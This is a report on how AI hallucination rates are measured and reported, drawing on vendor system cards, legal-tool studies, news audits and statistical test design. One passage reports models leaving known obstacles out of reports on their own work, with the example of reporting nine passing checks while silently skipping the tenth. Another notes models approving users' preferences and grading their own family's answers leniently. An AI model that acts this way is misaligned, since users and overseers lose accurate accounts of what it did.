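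Readers should want this kind of disclosure, and critics could quote the figures only because OpenAI published them. The case also shows how hard it is to follow a single measure over time. Four months later, the hallucination section of the GPT-5 system card reported results for SimpleQA but not PersonQA, so readers couldn't tell whether GPT-5 had reversed the rise.

A more recent case is GPT-6 Luna, which most free ChatGPT users have been getting since 7 October 2026. On 29 October OpenAI replaced it with a version meant to give shorter, less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in an appendix to the system card that the new version had higher factual error rates than the old one on all six measures. The new version still did better than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model.

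OpenAI showed the error rates, like the improvements, only in a chart, but the appendix gives numbers for health questions. The average reply became 12% shorter, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and scores fell on all four versions of HealthBench, from 50.4 to 48.2 on the main one and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the hard one. The scores are adjusted for length, so shorter replies alone shouldn't have lowered them.

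If a larger share of replies contained errors even though the replies were shorter, the individual claims would have become noticeably less reliable. OpenAI may have accepted this to make the chatbot less sycophantic, and some users will think that reasonable. But the announcement of a new tone gave them little reason to suspect that reliability might have dropped.

With August as the baseline, GPT-6 Luna had improved on every measure, so OpenAI could have reported only that comparison and left out the regression. A report on GPT-5.2 could similarly omit that GPT-5.1 had been a step backward.

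A model can become more misleading without its hallucination rate rising. In November, thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Suppose a model runs nine of ten requested checks, can't run the tenth, and reports only that the nine passed. A grader that looks for false claims will find none, but the user comes away believing something false.

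### Anthropic, Google and what outsiders can repeat

Google took a different approach when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its main factuality figure was a score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, rather than an improvement over an earlier model. The questions are public, so anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. But the score doesn't show what the model did when it didn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis measured that soon afterward and reported the 88% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Together, the two figures describe a model that knows a lot but rarely abstains when it doesn't know.

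The honesty section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same month, splits results for factual questions into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Readers can use these three shares to calculate every rate this report has discussed for short questions. Both examples are a year old, and developers change what they publish between releases, as OpenAI's cards show.

OpenAI tests for false statements in long replies to the kinds of things people ask, which the other two approaches largely miss. Nobody else can repeat the test, because the prompts come from users' private conversations. OpenAI's 2025 system card was easier to check because it also used two public prompt sets, LongFact and FActScore, and printed the grader's exact instructions in an appendix. The grader was o3, which was also one of the models under test. If o3 favored its own answers, the gap between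 it and the GPT-5 models would have looked smaller, so this bias would not undermine the result.

| Claim | Gives a level in the text | Counts wrong answers separately | Outsiders can repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on SimpleQA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 on LongFact and FActScore | No, only in a chart | Yes | Yes, with the published instructions |
| OpenAI's three 2026 prompt sets | No, only in a chart | Yes | No |
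| Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI has published less evidence for GPT-6's factuality than its wording suggests. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes Astra's factuality as state of the art. The text of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this by stating that Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations, with the largest gains at the fastest settings, which use the least reasoning. The rates are again in a chart, and OpenAI warns against reading them as production rates. Someone who runs Astra with a lot of reasoning should expect a smaller gain than the chart's best bars show. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update to the two smaller models, again has a section on flagged cases.

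thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, complained more generally that OpenAI's cards leave out much that Anthropic's contain. A developer could fix most of the problems with its hallucination claims cheaply, by printing the numbers from the chart in a table and running one public test alongside the private ones. It would not have to reveal any user's conversation to do either.

### Questions for any claim of fewer hallucinations

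- What was the error rate before, and what is it now?
- Which model is the baseline, and had that model been worse than the one before it?
- Does the figure count false claims or faulty replies, and do minor errors count?
- Did the average reply get longer or shorter, and did the model abstain more often?
- Who chose the prompts, and did they choose them because an earlier model had failed on them?
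- Has the developer trained the new model on those prompts or on similar ones?
- Did the test use the same version, reasoning setting and web access as the product you will use?
- How often does the grader miss errors, and how often does it flag true claims?
- Which results did the developer publish last time and leave out this time?
- Can anyone outside the company repeat at least part of the test?

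## What independent tests of deployed products show

Outsiders can test a finished product without its developer's help if they can get access to it. They measure what users receive, including the effect of any search tool or checking software the vendor has added to the model. Access is easy for a free chatbot but much harder for a subscription service, as a team from Stanford and Yale found when it tried to test legal research tools.

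### Legal research tools sold as hallucination-free

Most American lawyers look up court decisions and statutes on Westlaw, which belongs to Thomson Reuters, or on LexisNexis. In 2023 and early 2024 both companies added chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches the company's database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", but neither company published evidence for these claims.

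*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools on 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly in advance, so readers could check that they hadn't kept only the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice, and 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

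The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without citations. A fourth person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85% of them.

The fifth column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers, as a lawyer deciding whether to believe an answer would.

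| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 |

GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal research tools, so retrieval did help. Ask Practical Law AI had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but only because it didn't fully answer most questions. It searches articles by the company's lawyers and has no access to the cases.

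Westlaw's answers were the longest, and the researchers think this is one reason for its high error rate. If Lexis+ AI kept its usual error rate per word but wrote 350 words instead of 219, about 26% of its answers would contain an error. On that rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between the two products.

Many of the errors involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held. It also described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed the US Supreme Court, which a state court cannot do. Faulty reasoning about the documents it retrieved contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations. The most common problem for Lexis+ AI was retrieving the wrong documents, which occurred in 47% of its hallucinations.

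When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. The link worked, so the answer met, in the narrowest sense, LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free linked citations. The researchers point out that a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would also meet it.

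Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any that Westlaw has marked as bad law. If so, leaving out the citation removed the reader's best clue that the statement was wrong, and would also have raised the tool's score on a test of citation quality.

### The vendors' replies

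The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. After the study was published, the company complained in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it wasn't designed for, and gave them access to the Westlaw tool. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that this tool gave complete answers more often but hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

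Thomson Reuters replied that it had found about 90% accuracy in its own tests. It had used hundreds of questions like those customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, suggested that the study included types of questions the company very rarely or never sees.

Both figures could be right. Suppose the tool correctly answers 42% of the study's kind of question and every other question. Its overall accuracy would be 90% if about one in six customer questions were of the study's kind, and 71% if half were. The company may also have defined accuracy more loosely, for example by accepting correct answers without citations. Its reply includes neither the questions nor a definition of accuracy, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

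The objection that the questions were unusual is only partly convincing. The tools did best on questions with a false premise, probably the least typical in the set, and still hallucinated often on general research questions. However, Magesh and colleagues agree that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers receive hallucinations in practice. They chose difficult questions to test whether RAG had solved the problem, and rates of 17% and 33% both clearly show that it had not.

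LexisNexis said that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate and that it had released a better version in late April, just as the researchers were finishing their tests. Its marketing piece *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* presents the study's first version as a victory over Thomson Reuters, although the Thomson Reuters product in that comparison was Ask Practical Law AI.

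Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who led the research, told Law360 Pulse that companies should supply evidence when they claim that a system does not hallucinate, and that independent academics should not have to provide it for them.

### Retests of legal tools since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the 202 questions on the current products. Vaquill, which sells a competing tool, says in *Lexis AI vs Westlaw AI* that neither company has commissioned a new independent test. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, found only a few empirical studies, each covering particular tools on a different task.

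The closest thing to a retest is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), which asked AI tools to compare laws across the US states. One question was whether employers may make voluntary contributions to the state's unemployment fund to lower their tax rate. Westlaw's AI wrongly answered yes for 16 states. For Virginia, it acknowledged that the statutes it had found didn't mention such a rule, then inferred one from "general practice". This is the same kind of error as in 2024, but one question about employment law can't show whether the overall error rate has changed.

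Individual accounts also show that these errors still happen, though not how often. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of public defenders, one lawyer said that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that don't support the stated principle. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer assistant.

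People have attached old hallucination rates to new products. *Best AI Tools for Legal Research in 2026* (2026) lists Lexis+ with Protégé as having the "lowest tested hallucination rate (17%)". That rate comes from tests of Lexis+ AI that ended in April 2024, and Protégé came out in January 2025, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*. Protégé's rate might be much lower or, if its answers are longer, higher.

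### Pieces Technologies and its advertised rate

The Dallas company Pieces Technologies sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the software, which the company advertised as having a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces, after his office concluded that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing, and the settlement included no fine.

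For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its generative AI products, it must either define the measure and explain how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers what the products are for, what kinds of data and models went into them, and which known limitations or misuses could lead to harmful errors.

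An advertised rate of one severe hallucination per 100,000 could refer to summaries or to single statements, and it depends on who decides what counts as severe. If only one hallucination in 50 counts as severe, the overall hallucination rate is 50 times the advertised rate.

The method matters because such a low rate is very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that it is below one in 100,000, a tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that takes 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. An automatic grader would help, but if it wrongly flagged one correct summary in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real error at the advertised rate.

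The settlement gives hospitals a way to ask how the company arrived at its error rate figure, which buyers of most other AI products lack. It did not establish the product's true error rate.

### News questions put to consumer assistants

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of consumer chatbots in 2025. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists graded more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sources, context and the separation of opinion from fact.

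The testers found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. The rate of serious hallucinations was therefore between 20% and 45%, depending on how many of the faulty attributions credited a source with something it hadn't reported, since a missing source isn't a hallucination.

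Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025) treats the 45% as the share of wrong answers, but it is more than twice the share with major inaccuracies. The 45% is also an average across products that differed widely. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sources. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%.

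The study followed an earlier one by the BBC alone, described in The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists graded the same four assistants on 100 news questions and found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The later study's lower figure of 45% is not good evidence of improvement, since that study used different questions, more languages and graders from many more organizations. The graders in both studies also worked for broadcasters whose reporting the assistants use, often without payment. The results shouldn't be dismissed for that reason, but they would be stronger if people with no stake had regraded a sample.

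A 2026 audit on similar subjects avoided that conflict but had a different weakness. Forum AI, a start-up led by a former head of news partnerships at Meta, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health and foreign affairs. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and Grok had the highest rate, at nearly 52%. Forum also stated that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

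Forum graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts. If that grader catches 85% of the faulty answers and wrongly flags 15% of the good ones, the true error rate is 30%. If it wrongly flags only 3% of the good ones, the true rate is about 40%. An error rate of about a third is too high for a mediocre grader's mistakes to explain, but those mistakes might explain small differences between the four chatbots.

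### The same question on different days

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ten weeks in which its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. They annotated the replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The criteria were factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

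Full Fact describes the overall results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims circulating about the more sensitive subjects. The recurring errors were giving outdated figures and applying one nation's rules to the whole United Kingdom. One model gave an incoherent answer.

TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples:

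- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On other days the same models answered 2022.
- On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
- Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86 a week, a rate that the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025.
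- On 4 August Gemini put the number of people who had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026 at 12,210. It had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526 that included 1 August, so its answer covered one day too many.

The last error is hard to classify because both numbers were correct and appeared in the sources, and the subtraction was also correct.

Answers that change from day to day are a problem for any test that asks each question once. Suppose a chatbot always gets 18 of 22 questions right and has an independent 50% chance each day of getting each of the other four right. Its average accuracy is 91%, but its daily score could range from 82% to 100%. Over ten weeks it would have about four perfect days and about four days at 82%. A developer could therefore truthfully report no errors and a critic an error rate of 18%, depending on the day each ran the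 test.

Full Fact's daily repetition measures this day-to-day variation well, but it doesn't make the 22 questions more representative of what people ask. The Open Data Institute instead used more than 22,000 prompts about British public services in a 2026 test and found that models rarely admitted they did not know, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. That larger set is better than Full Fact's for estimating average performance.

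Full Fact will publish further reports over the next year, but it has already published its 22 questions and its answers to them. Chatbots that search the web can now find those answers, so a later improvement on the same questions may not extend to others. In an earlier trial in 2026, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months, and the chatbots corrected some of them only after Full Fact had published its own articles on the subject. Those corrections helped users, but they are weak evidence of how the chatbots handle false claims that nobody has checked yet. Full Fact could keep some questions private and compare the chatbots' results on those with their results on the published ones.

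### What a count of court cases can show

Courts regularly find that lawyers, or people representing themselves, have cited cases that do not exist. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the best-known public database of decisions in which a court dealt with material invented by an AI system. Voss reports that one public tracker listed 1,598 US cases by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 after filing briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

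Such counts show that the harm is real and that the people who file these documents often don't check them. They also give researchers a collection of actual errors to study. They can't show whether models hallucinate more or less than before, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI-written text. The number of recorded cases is the product of at least three quantities:

recorded cases = filings that used AI × share with an invented citation left in × share that a court noticed and wrote about

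If four times as many filings use AI and courts are four times as likely to notice an invented citation, the count rises sixteenfold with no change in the models. If the share of those filings with an invented citation also halves, the count still rises eightfold, the increase Voss reports. Both use and detection have probably risen. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases, and well-publicized sanctions remind them to.

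The size of the increase also depends on the tracker. *Best AI Tools for Legal Research in 2026* cites a different one, which recorded 1,348 incidents by April 2026, up from 87 a year earlier. That fifteenfold rise is almost twice the other tracker's over nearly the same period. A tracker that started late or recently widened its search will show faster growth.

The counts also miss invented cases that a lawyer deleted before filing and those that nobody noticed. They undercount the errors that Magesh and colleagues found most often, in which a real case doesn't support the claim it is cited for. An opposing lawyer can find out in seconds that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real one to see that the brief misdescribes it.

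### Fewer invented references from models, more in print

The best recent evidence of improvement concerns references. In November 2026, *Nature* reported on an analysis that retested 50 widely cited behaviors of language models, described in papers from late 2022 to late 2025. The researchers gave 20 models, released between mid-2024 and late 2026, the prompts that had originally revealed each behavior. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, the newest models never or almost never attributed information to academic sources that don't exist. Nearly half of the 50 behaviors had mostly disappeared, on average about 16 months after a paper described them.

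Newer models approve of users' preferences more often than older ones do, favor their own writing more strongly over writing by people and other models, and are worse at producing random numbers. Their preference for their own writing matters for factuality tests because a model may be too lenient when it grades answers from its own family.

The analysis is a blog post that has not been peer reviewed, and its design probably exaggerates the improvement somewhat. Researchers write papers about striking behaviors in current models, so a later model will tend to look better on those behaviors even if it has new faults that nobody has described. OpenAI's sets of user-flagged conversations have the same bias. The prompts were also public, so developers could have trained on them. Still, a change from frequent invention to almost none is too large for selection alone to explain, and web search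 is an obvious way to achieve it.

HalluHard's results look worse than the retest's. Even with search, about 6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims on research questions had a reference that failed. But HalluHard's models date from 2025, while the retest included models from late 2026. HalluHard's strict grading also counts some real papers as failures, and the retest used the original papers' prompts, which may be easier.

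A rate described as "almost never" can also be high enough to matter. If a test produces 100 references and all are real, the true rate of invention could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, an average biomedical paper, with about 39 references, would contain about one fake.

That average comes from an audit of published research that seems to contradict the retest more directly. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes the audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in *The Lancet*. The team checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, and flagged a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in any of four large databases. It flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers. The rate was about four fabricated references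 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The *Lancet* audit is better evidence than the court counts because its team used the same method for every year and knew how many papers it had searched. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* reports a similar level in a second study, in which a team from the US and Finland found more than 1,100 suspected fake references in half a million papers over almost the same period. That is about 22 per 10,000 papers, compared with an average of 16 in the *Lancet* audit. Even at the 2026 peak, only about one biomedical reference in 7,000 was fake.

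The rise in fake references in print could have happened even if models improved, because the audit counts fakes per paper, whether or not the paper's writers used a model. Suppose that in 2023 the writers of 1% of papers took references from a model, and that four fakes survived in every 100 of those papers. That gives four fakes per 10,000 papers overall. If the share rises to 30% and the number of surviving fakes falls to 1.9 per 100, the overall rate is 57 per 10,000. That is 14 times higher, although papers written with a model's help now contain about half as many fakes on average. The shares are made up, but they show why we can't tell from the published trend whether models have improved.

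Published papers also lag behind the models. The Decoder notes that a paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so most papers from early 2026 reflect models in use in mid-2025 or earlier. Many researchers also use older or free models, as Topaz told *Nature* when asked about the retest. The audit doesn't rule out other causes, such as more papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent research. Publishers' screening software has the opposite effect, because it removes fakes before publication.

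The retest and the two audits check only whether a cited source exists, which software can do with a database. They don't measure the error that Magesh and colleagues found in legal tools, where a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for. HalluHard also checks for that error, and models with search still failed most often there. Users of late-2026 models can probably worry less about invented papers, but they still have to open the real ones to see whether they support the claims.

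## Building a hallucination test that keeps its value

An organization can measure how often a model hallucinates on the questions its own staff or customers ask, which no published benchmark does. Official guidance on how to do this is new, and some of it is still in draft. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide to automated tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its intended readers include companies that deploy models without developing them. In August NIST proposed a four-stage method for organizations that want to build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

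In a fictional example of the procedure, a nonprofit that advises tenants on housing law has to choose between two models for a chatbot that will search the nonprofit's guidance pages and answer tenants' questions.

### Define an error and its cost

The nonprofit should write down what counts as an error before it looks at any replies, with help from subject experts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) show what happens without this step in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. They put 64 questions about voting rules and medical complaints to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and collected expert answers to the same questions. Software then scored every answer on 12 measures, including an overall hallucination score.

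On the medical questions, the physician's answers scored considerably worse than the model's. The software scored his answers 14.9 for the density of factual claims, against 5.0 for the model's, and found no references in them. He explained that doctors don't cite sources to patients, and when pressed for one, he named medical school.

Norman and colleagues conclude that experts have to take part from the start. The physician had only answered questions the researchers wrote, whereas a political practitioner had helped write the voting questions. I doubt this was the main cause, since software that rewards citations would have penalized a doctor's normal way of talking whoever wrote the questions. Either way, the nonprofit can check its definition by scoring a few dozen answers from its own lawyers by the same rules as the model's. If the lawyers seem to hallucinate, the definition is wrong.

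The test also needs a rough cost for each kind of failure. Suppose a wrong answer costs $120 on average to correct, and an abstention costs $8 because an adviser has to take the question. Answering is then worthwhile only if the model has more than about a 93% chance of being right (1 − 8/120). Confidence-threshold scoring uses the same reasoning.

### Take the prompts from real use

The best source of prompts is a random sample of what users have asked, with personal details removed. A service that hasn't launched can use questions from emails and phone calls. The test should also use the same search tool and instructions as the finished product. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to match the prompt format, style of interaction and difficulty of real use.

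Staff who pick prompts from memory will tend to pick the ones that went wrong. The nonprofit can detect this by comparing the test's mix of topics with that of a month of real questions.

The nonprofit may still want extra prompts on a rare topic where errors do serious harm, as long as it then weights the results by how often users ask about each topic. Suppose a tenth of all questions concern eviction, and the nonprofit tests 400 of those and 400 others. If the model gets 15% of the eviction questions and 4% of the others wrong, the plain average is 9.5%, but users would get wrong answers to only 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.1% of their questions.

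### Fix the unit and the treatment of abstention

Tenants act on whole replies, so the nonprofit counts faulty replies rather than faulty claims. It also records right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, as Bang and colleagues do in HalluLens. Every question in the HalluLens short-answer task has an answer on Wikipedia, so they count an abstention as a "false refusal".

Their results show why one number isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B refused 83% of the questions, answered about 9% correctly and got about 8% wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, refused 14%, answered about 13% correctly and got about 73% wrong. Llama looks excellent if you count only wrong answers, but hardly anyone would want to use a model that refuses so many questions.

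If an update lowers both a model's error rate and its number of right answers, the model may only have become more cautious. Testers also need to set the rules for scoring borderline replies before the test. For example, a reply that gives a tenant the wrong appeal deadline and adds "please confirm this" should probably count as wrong, because some tenants won't confirm it.

### Have people check the grader

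NAAIMES advises testers to validate automatic scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can shift a test toward what is easy for software to score. In this case, the test might check dates and amounts but not whether the advice fits the tenant's situation.

For each model, the nonprofit's lawyers should check replies the grader passed as well as those it flagged, for example every flagged reply and a random quarter of the rest. Two lawyers should label some of the same replies without seeing each other's verdicts. If they often disagree, the definition of an error is too vague, and the nonprofit should fix that before blaming the grader.

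### Choose the sample size first and report an interval

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends calculating the sample size in advance, from the smallest difference that would matter. For two error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of replies needed from each model is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. Detecting a fall from 6% to 3% takes 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.0291) / 0.0009, or about 750 replies per model.

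| Change in the share of faulty replies | Replies needed per model |
|---|---|
| 30% to 15% | 120 |
| 6% to 3% | 750 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 6% to 5% | 8,200 |

With only 200 replies per model, a real fall in the hallucination rate from 6% to 3% would be statistically significant about 30% of the time. A tester who found no significant difference could wrongly conclude that the new model was no better.

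These numbers assume perfect grading. If the grader catches 85% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 3% of good ones, the measured rates are 7.9% and 5.5%, and the test needs about 1,600 replies per model instead of 750. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of replies needed. With perfect grading, if both models fail on 2% of the prompts, only the first fails on 4% and only the second fails on 1%, about 435 prompts are enough.

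Repeating prompts is not a substitute for adding new ones. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, asked models about people and companies that appeared nowhere in a set of documents. Qwen3-Next-80B invented an answer 40.9% of the time with a small set of documents and 9.6% with a larger one. The small set had only about 11 such questions, each asked eight times, so a few questions that happened to trip up the model could dominate the result. That probably explains the gap better than the model becoming more careful with more to read.

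Repetition is still useful for testing whether a model is consistent. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model answers correctly every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that a rival's model led with 92.4%. A model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly has only a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row.

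A test that finds no errors needs an interval too. If the nonprofit checks 300 replies and all are correct, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of producing 300 correct replies in a row. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of replies, so supporting Pieces's advertised rate would take about 300,000 error-free summaries.

The interval also has to match the score being estimated. NIST distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on similar questions in general. The nonprofit needs the expected score, because future tenants will ask new questions. An interval based only on rerunning the same prompts would be too narrow.

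Rankings need the same caution. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing test results, includes a reanalysis of a public leaderboard in which a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But in a very large test, even a trivial gap can be significant, so the nonprofit should compare the interval with the difference it decided would matter.

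### Repeat the test after each update

A result applies only to the version the nonprofit tested, and an update can make a model less accurate, as happened with GPT-6 Luna. The nonprofit should record the model's exact version and settings with every result, and retest whenever either changes. If the old version is still available, the nonprofit should test both versions in the same week.

The grader may change too. The nonprofit can keep a few hundred old replies with the lawyers' verdicts and have the grader judge them again each time it runs the test. If the grader's verdicts on those replies have shifted, an apparent change in the model may come from the grader instead.

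Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With 12 updates a year and a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, there is a 46% chance of at least one even if the model never changes. Repeating the test on fresh prompts to confirm any worrying result cuts that to about 3%. However, if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the chance that both detect it is only 64%. The nonprofit might therefore switch back to the old version while it waits for the second result.

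### Replace the questions on a schedule

Private questions also lose value over time. The nonprofit sends them to the developer whenever it runs the test, so it should check whether its contract allows the developer to train on them. Its own staff are probably the bigger problem, because adjusting the chatbot's instructions until it passes the test fits the product to those 800 questions.

One solution is to replace a quarter of the questions every three months, so that none is more than a year old. Some questions will stop being useful sooner. In the retest that *Nature* covered, the behaviors that faded took 16 months on average to do so. But UA.News reports that one of them, a tendency to overcomplicate simple math problems, disappeared about six weeks after researchers described it.

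If errors fall on the old questions but not on the new ones, the test has lost some of its value. The new questions may also be harder, so the nonprofit should run an earlier version of the chatbot on both sets. If that version does equally well on both, a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the gap. With 600 old questions, 200 new ones and an error rate near 6%, chance can produce a gap of almost four points, so it may take several quarters of results to be sure.

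### Open tests, hidden tests and regenerated ones

Researchers disagree about whether test questions should be public. Norman and colleagues want questions, code and scores to be open, so that anyone can repeat a test and experts anywhere can correct or add questions. They also want developers to have tests they can repeat privately while building a model, instead of repeatedly submitting versions to a public test. In their example, a team in a 2015 image-recognition contest claimed a 10.2% relative improvement on the previous best result after submitting 200 models, more than all other entrants combined.

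That example is a good argument for private practice tests but a weak one for open scoring. Outsiders could count the team's submissions because the team had to send them to the contest. If the scoring data had been public, the team could have tried 200 models without anyone knowing.

Experts often charge several hundred dollars an hour, but Norman and colleagues argue that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model. Many teams can use the same expert answers, which stay valid until the law or the science changes. The researchers don't expect the market to supply such tests, because a company that paid for one would also help its competitors.

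Their argument about reuse depends on questions staying useful after publication. Bang and colleagues disagree, because they expect public questions to end up in training data. An expert's answer to a leaked question is still correct, but a model's right answer no longer shows that the model would know similar things.

HalluLens therefore writes new questions for each evaluation. The software picks 500 Wikipedia pages from each of ten difficulty levels, which are based on how central a page is in Wikipedia's network of links. A model writes a question about one section of each page, then answers it from that section in a separate step. The software discards questions whose answers are longer than ten words.

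Bang and colleagues acknowledge that changing the questions makes results harder to reproduce. But in their tests the scores varied little over three runs, with an average standard deviation below 1.01%. Chance alone would produce about that much variation for a model that attempted half of the 5,000 questions, so writing new questions seems to add little noise.

The automatic answer keys are a bigger weakness. The researchers checked a sample and found that 97.2% were correct. With 2.8% wrong, a fall in a model's true error rate from 6% to 3% would be measured as a fall from 8.6% to 5.7%, about a third instead of a half. New questions also don't stop a developer from training on many similar questions about Wikipedia.

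Bang and colleagues have no regenerated test for errors about a supplied document, because the model that writes the answer key could misread the document too. Roig, of Kamiwaza AI, avoids this by starting with the answers. His software, RIKER, generates fictional facts about tenants, rents and employees, stores them in a database, and uses templates to turn them into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. It scores replies against the database without a grading model. The best models' accuracy varied by less than 2% across four separately generated sets. But the documents are artificial, and Roig claims only that a system that fails on them will fail on real documents, not that a system that passes will do well on real ones.

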